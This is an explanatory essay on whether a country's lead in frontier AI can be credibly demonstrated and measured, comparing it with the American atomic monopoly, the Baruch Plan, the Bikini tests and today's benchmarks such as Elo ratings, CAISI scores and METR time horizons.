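# Demonstrating and Measuring an AI Lead, Compared with the Atomic Bomb

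## What a rival would have to believe

A country leads in artificial intelligence (AI) when its best systems outperform those of its nearest rival. Several writers on AI strategy want the leading country to use that advantage while it lasts to settle rules for the technology that its rivals will accept. The atomic bomb is the usual precedent, but an AI lead is much harder to prove. One American bomb destroyed the centre of Hiroshima in August 1945, so other governments could see for themselves that the weapon worked. An AI developer with a better model announces it, publishes test scores and may let customers try it, but keeps the method secret. A foreign ministry can learn from the announcement that the company claims an improvement, but not how big the improvement is, whether it would matter in a conflict, or how soon its own country's companies will match it.

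The relevant models are frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In the study of international politics, a regime is an agreed set of rules with a way to check and enforce them. The United States proposed such a regime for atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

When it made that proposal, the United States had a monopoly, meaning that no rival had the capability at all, and it kept the monopoly until the first Soviet test in 1949. A lead is weaker. It is an advantage in capability over the nearest rival, and its size can vary and change over time. Nobody has a monopoly on frontier AI models, though one developer may be alone in having a particular ability for some months. K. Eric Drexler (2019) drew a similar distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He took from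 the philosopher Nick Bostrom the idea of a "superpower", an advantage so great that its owner outdoes the rest of the world combined in some critical task, such as hacking. Only one party at a time can have it. Drexler used "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. If two countries both owned systems that could break into almost any of today's computer networks, each would have a supercapability, but neither would have a superpower. A leader could therefore prove that its system has extraordinary abilities without showing that it is ahead of its rivals.

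### Using a temporary lead to build a regime

The fullest statement of the proposal comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) describes him as a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable people at most mental work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would compress decades of military progress into a few years. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 as a comparison, in which a technological advantage of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition defeat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, 292 people died on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. He thinks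 a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be worth as much, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI systems began rapidly improving their successors.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early treaty, made before anybody is so far ahead, "fanciful". He argues that if a few months' advantage decides everything, each party has an overwhelming reason to start a secret crash programme, and to fear that the other has already started one. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He wants the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead and use part of that lead to work on safety. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it would offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs and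 a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for accepting nonproliferation and safety rules. He expects them to agree because they will know that they cannot win, and he wants the offer made partly to head off a last-ditch attack on Western AI projects.

He presents this as the path that worked for nuclear weapons, with help on peaceful uses of atomic energy offered in exchange for nonproliferation and backed by American military power. The dates don't fit the argument well. The offer Washington made while it alone had the bomb failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, nineteen years after the American monopoly ended, and by then five states had tested nuclear weapons.

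Other people hold versions of the same view. Max Tegmark argues against it in his essay *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and the RAND Corporation call the strategy the "entente", and that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Drexler describes security services that people with very capable AI and enough time to prepare could build, though he does not present them as an offer to rivals. The services would be truly impartial and defensive, tested in advance against simulated attackers, with surveillance and physical protection ample enough to hold regardless of what a hostile party wants. His main worry is AI systems that do not share human values, but he means the protection to work against hostile people too. This is hard, he says, because most defence today depends on weapons that can also attack, so one country's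 precautions look like threats to another. If a leader could build protection that was useless for attack, rivals would have less to fear from it, and the leader would need to make fewer promises.

### Four beliefs

A rival government will accept a deal like this only if it believes that the capability exists, that it is large enough to matter, that the lead will last too long for waiting to be worthwhile, and that the leader will keep its side of the deal. A rival that doubts the capability will ignore the offer, and one that expects to catch up within the year will stall. One that is sure of the capability and the lead but distrusts the leader may do something much worse.

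It is harder for a rival to establish that an AI capability exists than that a missile does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't easily be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that existing assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They conclude that governments will probably disagree about how AI has changed the balance of power, and that two sides could go to war with each expecting to win. A rival may also discount a true announcement as marketing, or suspect that a modest one conceals something better.

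The size of the capability matters only because of what it would let the leader do. A higher score on a programming test matters to a general only if it changes the result of some conflict, and there is a large gap between the two. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a later post on Drexler's blog, stresses that systems that excel in controlled settings often fail badly against an adversary trying to defeat them, and that weapons have repeatedly surprised the armies that first used them. The hardest case is nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner believes that a superintelligent state could find its enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with swarms of tiny drones, and shoot down whatever was left. The political scientist James Fearon, as Rendall and colleagues report, thinks that countermeasures could thwart such plans even if superintelligence devised them. Both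 are arguing about machines that nobody has built, so a Chinese official could accept every published measurement of an American model, still side with Fearon, and see no reason to sign anything.

To decide whether to wait, the rival has to forecast how fast both it and the leader will progress. Theft makes this harder. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so weak that China could easily steal the main algorithms, which someone could explain in an hour-long call, or even a finished model. If he was right, a rival might know that the lead was not real while the leader still believed in it. The post on Drexler's blog gives an example of such one-sided knowledge in Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. The rival could also underestimate the lead. If AI speeds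 up AI research, the gap may widen while the rival waits, leaving it in a weaker position than when it first refused.

The last belief differs from the others because it is about what a government will choose to do later, when the rival may no longer be able to object. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is hard to believe when its maker will later have the power and a reason to break it. AI makes this harder because private companies build the capability and a government makes the promise. The rival has to trust the government's word, its control over the companies, and later governments' willingness to honour the agreement.

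### Demonstrations and credible signals

A demonstration is an event that lets a rival see a capability work instead of having to take the leader's word for it. Hiroshima was one, though the United States bombed the city to win a war. Credible signals are a broader category, covering any act or disclosure that a state could not copy without the capability or would not copy without the intention.

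Selling a used car involves signals of both quality and intention. Any owner can say that the engine is sound, so the claim tells the buyer almost nothing. Letting the buyer's own mechanic take the car for an afternoon is a signal that a bluffer cannot copy, because the owner of a car with a cracked engine block can make the same offer but cannot produce the same result. Yet the buyer still has no evidence that the owner will hand over the car after being paid. The owner can signal that intention by, for example, leaving the keys and papers with somebody they both trust until the payment clears, which an owner who meant to keep the car would not do.

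A demonstration can settle whether an AI capability exists, and a well-chosen one can suggest how much it matters. It gives a rival weaker evidence about whether the lead will last through the next year, since three other models could match by September a model that had no equal in March. It gives no evidence that the leader will keep a promise. To show its intentions, the leader would also have to send other signals, which usually require giving something up.

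### Why a proven lead makes the promise harder to believe

To accept Aschenbrenner's deal, a rival would have to believe it had lost and then rely on the winner's restraint. Suppose the rival accepts that the capability is real, that it could disarm a nuclear power, and that nobody will catch up. Refusing the deal would then be hopeless, but the leader could break its word at little risk, because the rival could no longer punish it. The leader would also have little left to gain from the rival's goodwill. Before its lead is complete, it wants the rival not to attack its data centres, but afterwards, on Aschenbrenner's own account, an attack would no longer threaten it.

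Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty because he thinks any party might secretly start a crash programme and gain a decisive edge. The same objection applies here, since the party best placed to do that after a deal is the leader, which already has the models, the chips and the researchers. Inspecting the rival's laboratories would not protect the rival, and he does not say how the rival would inspect the leader's. He writes that it "will be difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use the power that superintelligence will confer, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition will be restraint enough. A government in Beijing is unlikely to stake its survival on that hope, particularly when the same essay lists the regime's crimes at length and says that the free world must prevail over it.

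Rendall and colleagues say that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington would want a safety regime once it had won. They note that the Trump administration has declared its aim of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States who had never made the promise.

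The rival may, however, have no better choice. A doubtful promise can still be better than certain defeat, and the larger the lead, the worse the alternative. Whether this outweighs the rival's doubts depends on what it can still do when the offer arrives, which formal models of bargaining treat as a question of timing. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that rivals will have a limited window before the front-runner pulls away for good, and a strong incentive to disable its computing clusters during it. The post on Drexler's blog says that a state that thinks it is losing, rightly or wrongly, might consider extreme responses, including a high-altitude nuclear explosion offshore that would wreck data centres with an electromagnetic pulse. On that view, even the prospect of a front-runner becoming confident of victory is dangerous.

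How likely such an attack is remains in dispute. Rendall and colleagues list reasons for doubt: cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, and policymakers who have never seen superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Such disbelief currently offers some protection against preventive war, and Rendall and colleagues think the risk would be greatest if one side could plainly see the other's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. A leader that supplied convincing proof of its lead would remove that protection when its promise was least trustworthy.

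A smaller lead eases this difficulty but creates another. A rival that still trusts its nuclear forces can punish a broken promise, so it can accept one more safely. But it also has less reason to accept, and more reason to think it will gain by waiting. Some scholars hope that advanced AI will help governments make binding commitments, which Rendall and colleagues mention among its potential benefits. The rival would first have to be convinced that the mechanism was binding, and if the leader had built the AI behind it, the rival would again have to trust the leader.

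## What the atomic bomb showed, and how Moscow answered

Almost four years before Hiroshima, Soviet leaders had good evidence that an atomic bomb was possible, but they did little about it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a 1941 British government report, which concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work would take two or three years. A Soviet agent got the report to Moscow that October. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was advancing on the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence and the police, thought his British informants' material was too good and suspected a trap.

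Better evidence then came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He supplied a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions and reported that the Americans planned to test it in July 1945 and, if it worked, to use it against Japan. Yet in May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. A Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Beria had feared from the beginning that the enemy was luring the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future, according to the Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book of that name. Holloway concludes that Beria, Stalin and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not understand before August 1945 how much the bomb would matter in international relations.

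### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August ended doubt about the bomb. On 20 August Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee on the atomic bomb, and a new directorate began to manage the plants the project would need. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, and in January 1946 told him to work "on a Russian scale". The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked European Russia. Even so, by 1951 more than 600,000 people worked for the project in some way, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

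A public explosion therefore persuaded Stalin when secret documents, which an enemy could have forged, had not, even though some of them were far more informative. It also led him to build his own bomb as fast as he could, so the explosion probably shortened the American monopoly that it had proved.

The American government then published the Smyth Report (August 1945), an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth that outlined how the bomb had been made. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early nuclear diplomacy written partly with AI in mind, cites the historian Michael Gordin's view that the report revealed the scale of the effort, hinted at which methods might work and, by what it left out, at which probably would not. A Russian translation helped Soviet engineers, who in 1946 were struggling with their first experimental reactor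 and with separating uranium on a large scale. Hiroshima had already shown that the bomb worked, so the report helped the Soviet programme without making the American demonstration any more persuasive.

### How many bombs there were

Hiroshima showed what one bomb could do to a city. The monopoly's value in a war also depended on how many bombs the United States had, and it had very few. The Carnegie Quarterly gives nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, and Zaidi and Dafoe give more than a hundred for 1949.

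According to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the US government kept even basic facts about the production, design and yield of the bombs highly secret. It had a particular reason to hide how few it had. Zaidi and Dafoe count the possible exposure of that small number among the risks that an agreement on international control carried for the United States. But Holloway found that Soviet leaders knew, thanks to Fuchs, that the Americans had only a handful of bombs, too few to be a serious threat to so large a country. Soviet leaders probably had an estimate rather than exact totals, but Stalin still probably knew more about the arsenal than American newspaper readers did.

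The Soviet Union could also counter the bombs with its army. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999), a study of Stalin's cables to Molotov in 1945 and 1946, describes how the French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, warned his Western colleagues in the spring of 1946 that he could not take a very strong line with Molotov. Soviet troops were in Germany, and Bidault twice raised the possibility of Cossacks on the Place de la Concorde. American officials had similar worries. They had sent most of their soldiers home and relied on atomic bombs to offset the Soviet advantage in troops in Europe, while Stalin thought his larger conventional forces could offset the bombs. The American monopoly in 1946 gave the United States nothing like the disarming lead that Aschenbrenner's offer depends on.

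American officials understood that much depended on how many bombs they had. In 1947, when the United States had thirteen atomic bombs, a board that reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that such weapons, "if used in numbers", could nullify any nation's military effort and stop its society from recovering for a long time.

### How long the monopoly would last

In September 1944, before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leading managers of American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, almost exactly four years after Hiroshima. Counted from their memorandum, the estimate was about a year too short.

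People who made later predictions had more information but were less accurate. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union had too little precision industry and too few skilled workers and scientists to come close to repeating it. He compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet test a year later surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

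Much of the American confidence rested on uranium. Groves had tried to buy up the world's supply, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the known uranium and thorium. He thought that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore, and that using it quickly would take a revolution in extraction techniques. He was right that the Soviet project was in trouble. In August 1945 its managers did not know where they would get their uranium, and Holloway calls the early search "kind of a panic". But Soviet teams found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first reactor. In 1946 they also found large ore deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. American intelligence knew of the shortage but was slow to see that it was ending.

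American analysts were also wrong to assume that Soviet engineers could not work on every part of the problem at once. The engineers pursued all the routes to a bomb in parallel, much as the Manhattan Project had, and used prisoners from the labour camps for the manual work. In November 1946 the Berlin press reported that Soviet factories were copying the B-29, the American bomber that had carried the bombs to Japan. The US Air Force dismissed the story and began to worry about Soviet bombers only when three of the copies appeared at an air display in 1947.

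Spying accounts for part of the error, but probably not most of it. According to the best estimates in Holloway's book, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information, so Fuchs and the other spies saved it two or three years. The rest of the error came from misjudging Soviet industry and science. Before the war, Soviet physicists had worked out many of the conditions for an explosive chain reaction, which is why they could make such good use of what the spies sent.

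These forecasts also made each side less willing to settle. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that most American policymakers didn't worry enough about an arms race, because they expected to keep the monopoly for many years and to stay ahead afterwards. They therefore saw little need to make large concessions for an agreement. Stalin expected to catch up, so he had little reason to accept terms that would keep his country in second place. Both sides could see that only the United States had the bomb, but they disagreed about how long that would last.

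Stalin's government kept its successful 1949 test secret and made misleading claims once the test became public. Holloway takes this as a sign that Stalin did not feel any safer for having the bomb. He had reason to hide it, because the test alarmed the Americans before the Soviet Union had a significant arsenal.

### Refusing to look frightened

The wartime allies held their first meeting after Japan's surrender in London, starting on 11 September 1945. Their foreign ministers were there to draft peace treaties, but they quarrelled over whether to recognise the pro-Soviet governments of Romania and Bulgaria and over who would supervise the occupation of Japan. Stalin directed Molotov by cable, often more than once a day. On 27 September he warned Molotov that the Allies were trying "to break your will and force you into making concessions", and told him to show complete adamancy. If the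 conference failed, Stalin wrote, the failure would be that of James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, and they need not grieve over it. The conference ended a few days later without even a joint statement.

Pechatnov believes Stalin was especially tough because he thought this was the best way to make the Americans' new weapon worthless in negotiations. This is his interpretation, since the cables he quotes from London do not mention the bomb, and there are other explanations. Stalin wanted to secure his hold on Eastern Europe whatever weapons the Americans had, and Pechatnov also thinks Stalin needed an external enemy to keep his lieutenants in line. Holloway, working from other evidence, reaches a similar conclusion about the bomb. He describes a deliberate policy of breaking the American monopoly and, in the meantime, denying the United States any political benefit from it.

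In a cable of 9 December 1945 Stalin turned this into a general rule. He accused Molotov of having given way to American "pressure and intimidation", and wrote that with partners like the United States and Britain "we cannot achieve anything serious if we begin to give in to intimidation". His example was minor. Molotov had relaxed the censorship of foreign journalists in Moscow, which bothered Stalin because the foreign press had taken it to mean that the Russians were ready to make concessions.

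Later that month Byrnes came to Moscow to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet side put the subject last on a long agenda, and Holloway thinks they were pretending to be indifferent. At a Kremlin reception on Christmas Eve, Molotov jokingly asked Conant, who was there as an atomic adviser, to show the guests the bomb in his waistcoat pocket. Stalin cut him off, said the bomb was too serious to joke about, and praised the scientists who had made it. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen thought he was watching Stalin change Soviet policy and start to take the weapon seriously. But Beria's committee had already been at work for four months, so Stalin had changed only what he was willing to show. Some guests wondered whether Stalin and Molotov had staged the scene.

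Zaidi and Dafoe report that Byrnes began as a hawk but accepted a plan for international control late in 1945, after realising that the bomb was not helping him in his dealings with the Soviet Union.

Stalin refused to look frightened, but he still gave way at times. In September 1946 he called off a campaign of pressure on Turkey after the American and British governments showed that they would resist it and started military preparations. That November he told Molotov to make "all possible concessions" to Byrnes so that they could finish the peace treaties. American power evidently influenced him, though these cables don't show how much of that influence came from the bomb. Holloway adds that Stalin's policy of refusing to look frightened probably broke up the wartime alliance faster than he had expected.

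### The stages of the Baruch Plan

The American proposal for international control began with the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a State Department committee finished in March 1946. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, developed many of its ideas. The report started from the premise that inspection alone would not work, because inspectors would have to find a secret bomb project in a country that was free to run its own nuclear plants. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would have them all if the system collapsed.

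In March President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch made the plan harsher. He wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. He left mining and refining to private industry. He presented the revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve countries, on 14 June 1946.

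Moscow's main problem with Baruch's plan was the order of its steps. The idea of moving in stages came from a plan Bush wrote in November 1945. Countries would first share basic science, then accept inspection while gradually exchanging information about materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Baruch's version began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal some of its most closely guarded secrets while the United States gave up little at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could take the information and then abandon the process with little loss. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and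 that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Every country would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any it had within three months, and arrangements for checking compliance would come later. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. This would have disarmed the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, and left it with no reliable way to find out whether anyone else was building them. Historians doubt that the Soviet government expected anyone to accept the plan. American officials, who believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe, would not give up the bomb until controls were in place.

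Each plan required the other side to take the first irreversible step. Baruch could say that the United States would eventually destroy its bombs, but the only guarantee was an American promise. When someone reminded two Soviet observers of this promise on an American ship that summer, they answered, "But we don't believe you." One of them, Semyon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet project, told another passenger that the plan would leave the Americans with all the factories, materials and experience for making atomic bombs, and everyone else with nothing. His point held even if the United States destroyed every weapon, because it could make more.

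The Soviet position became more flexible in the autumn, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay on cables from Stalin's files, traces the change. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that the country was stuck in a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose any kind of verification. At the end of the month Molotov told the General Assembly that if one side had atomic bombs, "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side". In November he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed.

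It is hard to say how much of this was sincere. Stalin could support inspection in principle at little risk while the two sides were so far apart on everything else. The Wilson Center essay attributes the interest in a reasonable-sounding alternative to his wish to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. That October, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his country wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies" without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Lindsay concluded that the Russians would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs.

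At the end of December, ten of the Commission's members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so in practice the plan had failed, though debate continued into 1948.

### The tests at Bikini

While the Commission was discussing the abolition of atomic weapons, the United States exploded two of them at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The US Navy wanted to learn what the bomb would do to warships and to show that fleets still had a future. It assembled more than ninety target ships, including captured German and Japanese vessels. The government also arranged for foreigners to watch. The State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic Representatives* (1946), a telegram sent in early May on Truman's authority, invited every country on the Commission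 to name two official observers and a journalist, and offered to carry them to the site on an American naval ship.

The display was certainly deliberate, but it is less clear whether the government also meant it to put pressure on the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive commentary says only that officials "may well have" seen the tests as strengthening their hand with Moscow. Conant argued in private that the Russians were more likely to agree to control if the United States stayed strong and kept making bombs. Senator Scott Lucas feared that a "grandiose display of atomic power" would worsen international tensions. Truman postponed the first test from 15 May to 1 July because it conflicted with the talks at the United Nations. The new date fell seventeen days after Baruch's speech and twelve days after Gromyko's reply.

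The first test went badly as a demonstration. The bomb missed its target by 1,500 to 2,000 feet and destroyed a ship that carried many of the measuring instruments. Five ships sank and about forty were damaged. The reporters and foreign guests watched from some twenty miles away, where, according to an American colonel aboard one of the ships, the heat, blast and sound were only faintly perceptible. Most of the press treated the test as close to a dud. A report written a few weeks later found that radiation would have killed the crew of every ship within a mile. The observers could not see radiation, the bomb's deadliest effect, and the government kept the report top secret.

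Secrecy may have contributed to the miss. The bomb's shape made it fall unpredictably, and Groves had been unwilling to share complete information about its flight, apparently even with the airmen who had to drop it. The second test, an underwater explosion on 25 July, was much more impressive. It threw a million tons of water over a mile into the air and contaminated the surviving ships so badly that the Navy soon had to give up trying to clean them. Firing two bombs before an audience used up a large part of a stockpile of nine. A third test never took place, partly because Groves insisted that nothing should interfere with building up the stockpile.

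The main source for the Soviet reaction is second-hand. The *Interview with Dr Paul S Galtsoff* (1946) is an unsigned American summary of a conversation with a Russian-born marine biologist who sailed with the observers and talked at length with Alexandrov. Galtsoff read to the interviewer from a diary entry he had made on the night of 26 July. According to the diary, Alexandrov called the whole operation a show "to frighten the Soviets", who were "not afraid". He also called the first test "a flop" and said its failure had forced the Americans to compromise over Trieste, the port that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed.

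His account of Trieste does not fit Stalin's cables. On 23 June 1946, a week before the first test, Stalin wrote to Molotov that they must not wreck the Paris conference over the city, and he authorised the fallback positions that led to the compromise of 3 July. Galtsoff suspected that Alexandrov was passing a "subtle bluff" to the American government, since he seemed to discuss politics only with the two government employees among the passengers. When the party landed in San Francisco, Alexandrov told the press that Soviet work on a bomb was further along than people thought, and that his country would invite foreigners to its own test in Siberia. He denied it the next day, and from then on a woman from the Soviet consulate accompanied him everywhere.

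But he may have meant what he said about the flop. The two Soviet observers sent reports to Moscow, which officials worked into a memorandum for Molotov that described "general disappointment" with the explosion in the first test. According to a note by the State Department's editors, Soviet newspapers gave their readers much the same impression of the tests. An American show of strength had thus given the Soviet government partly valid evidence that the bomb was less terrible than people had supposed. Galtsoff's diary also records Alexandrov calling the bomb a very powerful weapon, so he had not dismissed it.

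The tests did give the Soviet project one useful thing, a witness. Beria, anxious about failure, had insisted that his scientists copy the American design. Immediately after their first test in 1949, he reportedly telephoned the physicist Mikhail Mescheryakov, who had observed the American tests with Alexandrov, to ask whether the explosion had looked like the American one.

### Why the talks failed

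The veto got the most attention at the time, but it probably mattered little for enforcement. The only real punishment for a great power that broke the agreement would be war, which no Security Council voting rule could prevent or guarantee. The veto mattered more as protection against being outvoted, since most members of the United Nations leaned towards the United States. Stalin had been furious when the presence of France and China in London allowed Byrnes to raise the question of majorities and minorities. Even if Baruch had given way on the veto, though, the stages of his plan would still have required the Soviet Union to disclose its resources first.

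Inspection was a deeper problem. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side exposes the other to attack. Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind on Soviet territory. Inspectors in 1946 would have found that the Soviet Union was short of uranium and years from a working bomb, and he had every reason to keep the Americans unsure of this. American planners needed that information, as their surprise at the Soviet test in 1949 showed. Perhaps no inspection scheme could have satisfied both governments.

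Distrust had been growing since early 1945 over Poland, Romania, Germany and later Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spying made it worse. The bomb also added to this distrust, so the distrust is not a fully separate cause. Holloway argues that American hopes of using the bomb as political leverage, and Soviet fears that this would work, helped spoil relations between the two countries.

The explanation with the most support among historians is that Stalin wanted his own bomb and would not have traded it for any treaty. Gromyko said so forty years later, adding that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. A recollection that old is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the crash programme of August 1945 and with what Sobolev told Lindsay. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they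 used it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Holloway thinks this would probably have made no difference. Stalin feared the American monopoly more than the bomb itself, and a Soviet bomb was the obvious way to end it.

The American government was not an eager partner either. Many officials saw the bomb as the main defence of Western Europe, and by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up any hope it had for the talks and continued them for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced too many obstacles for better diplomacy to have saved it. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know far less about the Soviet side than about the American.

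None of these obstacles came from doubt about whether the bomb existed, since nobody in Moscow questioned that after August 1945. That certainty did not make Stalin accept inspection or trust an American promise. Instead, proof of the American monopoly made ending it urgent for him.

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that international control might have succeeded if the Soviet Union had accepted a junior place in the world, or if the United States had stopped the Soviet programme by force. It might also have succeeded if the two countries had been equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to reach. These conditions are not encouraging for a country that hopes to use a lead. They note that international control may be harder for AI. A nuclear arsenal gains little further value once it can survive an attack and retaliate, so a country that is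 behind can eventually have enough. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which that would be true of AI.

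## How an AI lead is measured, and what the measurements miss

Stalin relied on spies to learn roughly how many atomic bombs the Americans had. A government that wants to know how far ahead another country is in AI can start with public information. Developers and independent testers publish new scores almost every week, and researchers turn them into estimates such as "seven months behind". For one Chinese model released in April 2026, the estimates range from two months to more than ten. The differences come partly from the choice of tests and partly from the arithmetic, and the tests leave out several of the things a rival would most want to know.

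### The yardsticks

Most comparisons start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of bugs in real open-source software, and a model's score is the percentage it fixes. Percentages are easy to understand but hard to compare near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's failures, while going from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths.

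Head-to-head ratings don't need an answer key. A user sees two anonymous answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a formula from competitive chess turns thousands of these votes into Elo ratings. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A model rated D points above another should win a share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons, which is about 54% for a 27.7-point lead and about 57% for a 46.3-point lead. Many users ask questions that both models can answer, and then the vote depends on length or tone, so two models can have close ratings and still differ a great deal on work that only one of them can do.

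Other researchers merge many benchmarks into one scale. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an unknown ability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ. The method assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model has a one-half chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

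CAISI measures a model's ability in points, and each additional 200 points triples its odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI calls these Elo scores too, but they aren't interchangeable with the ratings from users' votes, because CAISI's scores predict whether a model will solve a task and the vote ratings predict which answer people will prefer.

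Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a similar composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It gives the other scores with a margin of error. GPT-5.5 Pro, the leading model of April 2026, has 161.7 points, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9.

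Officials can learn little from an index number about what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on long tasks, publishes a more concrete measure, the time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A five-hour job is easy to picture, but a model with a five-hour horizon fails half of such jobs, and the horizon doesn't show which ones.

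Outsiders can also compare what goes into the models, usually by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In a comparison of American and Chinese models, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 5 × 10^26 operations, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, around 4 × 10^24. Kimi K2 Thinking used less than a hundredth as many operations as Grok 4 but scored only about two points lower on Epoch's index. GPT-5 scored higher than both with perhaps an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but unless they are wildly wrong, training compute is not a good guide to scores.

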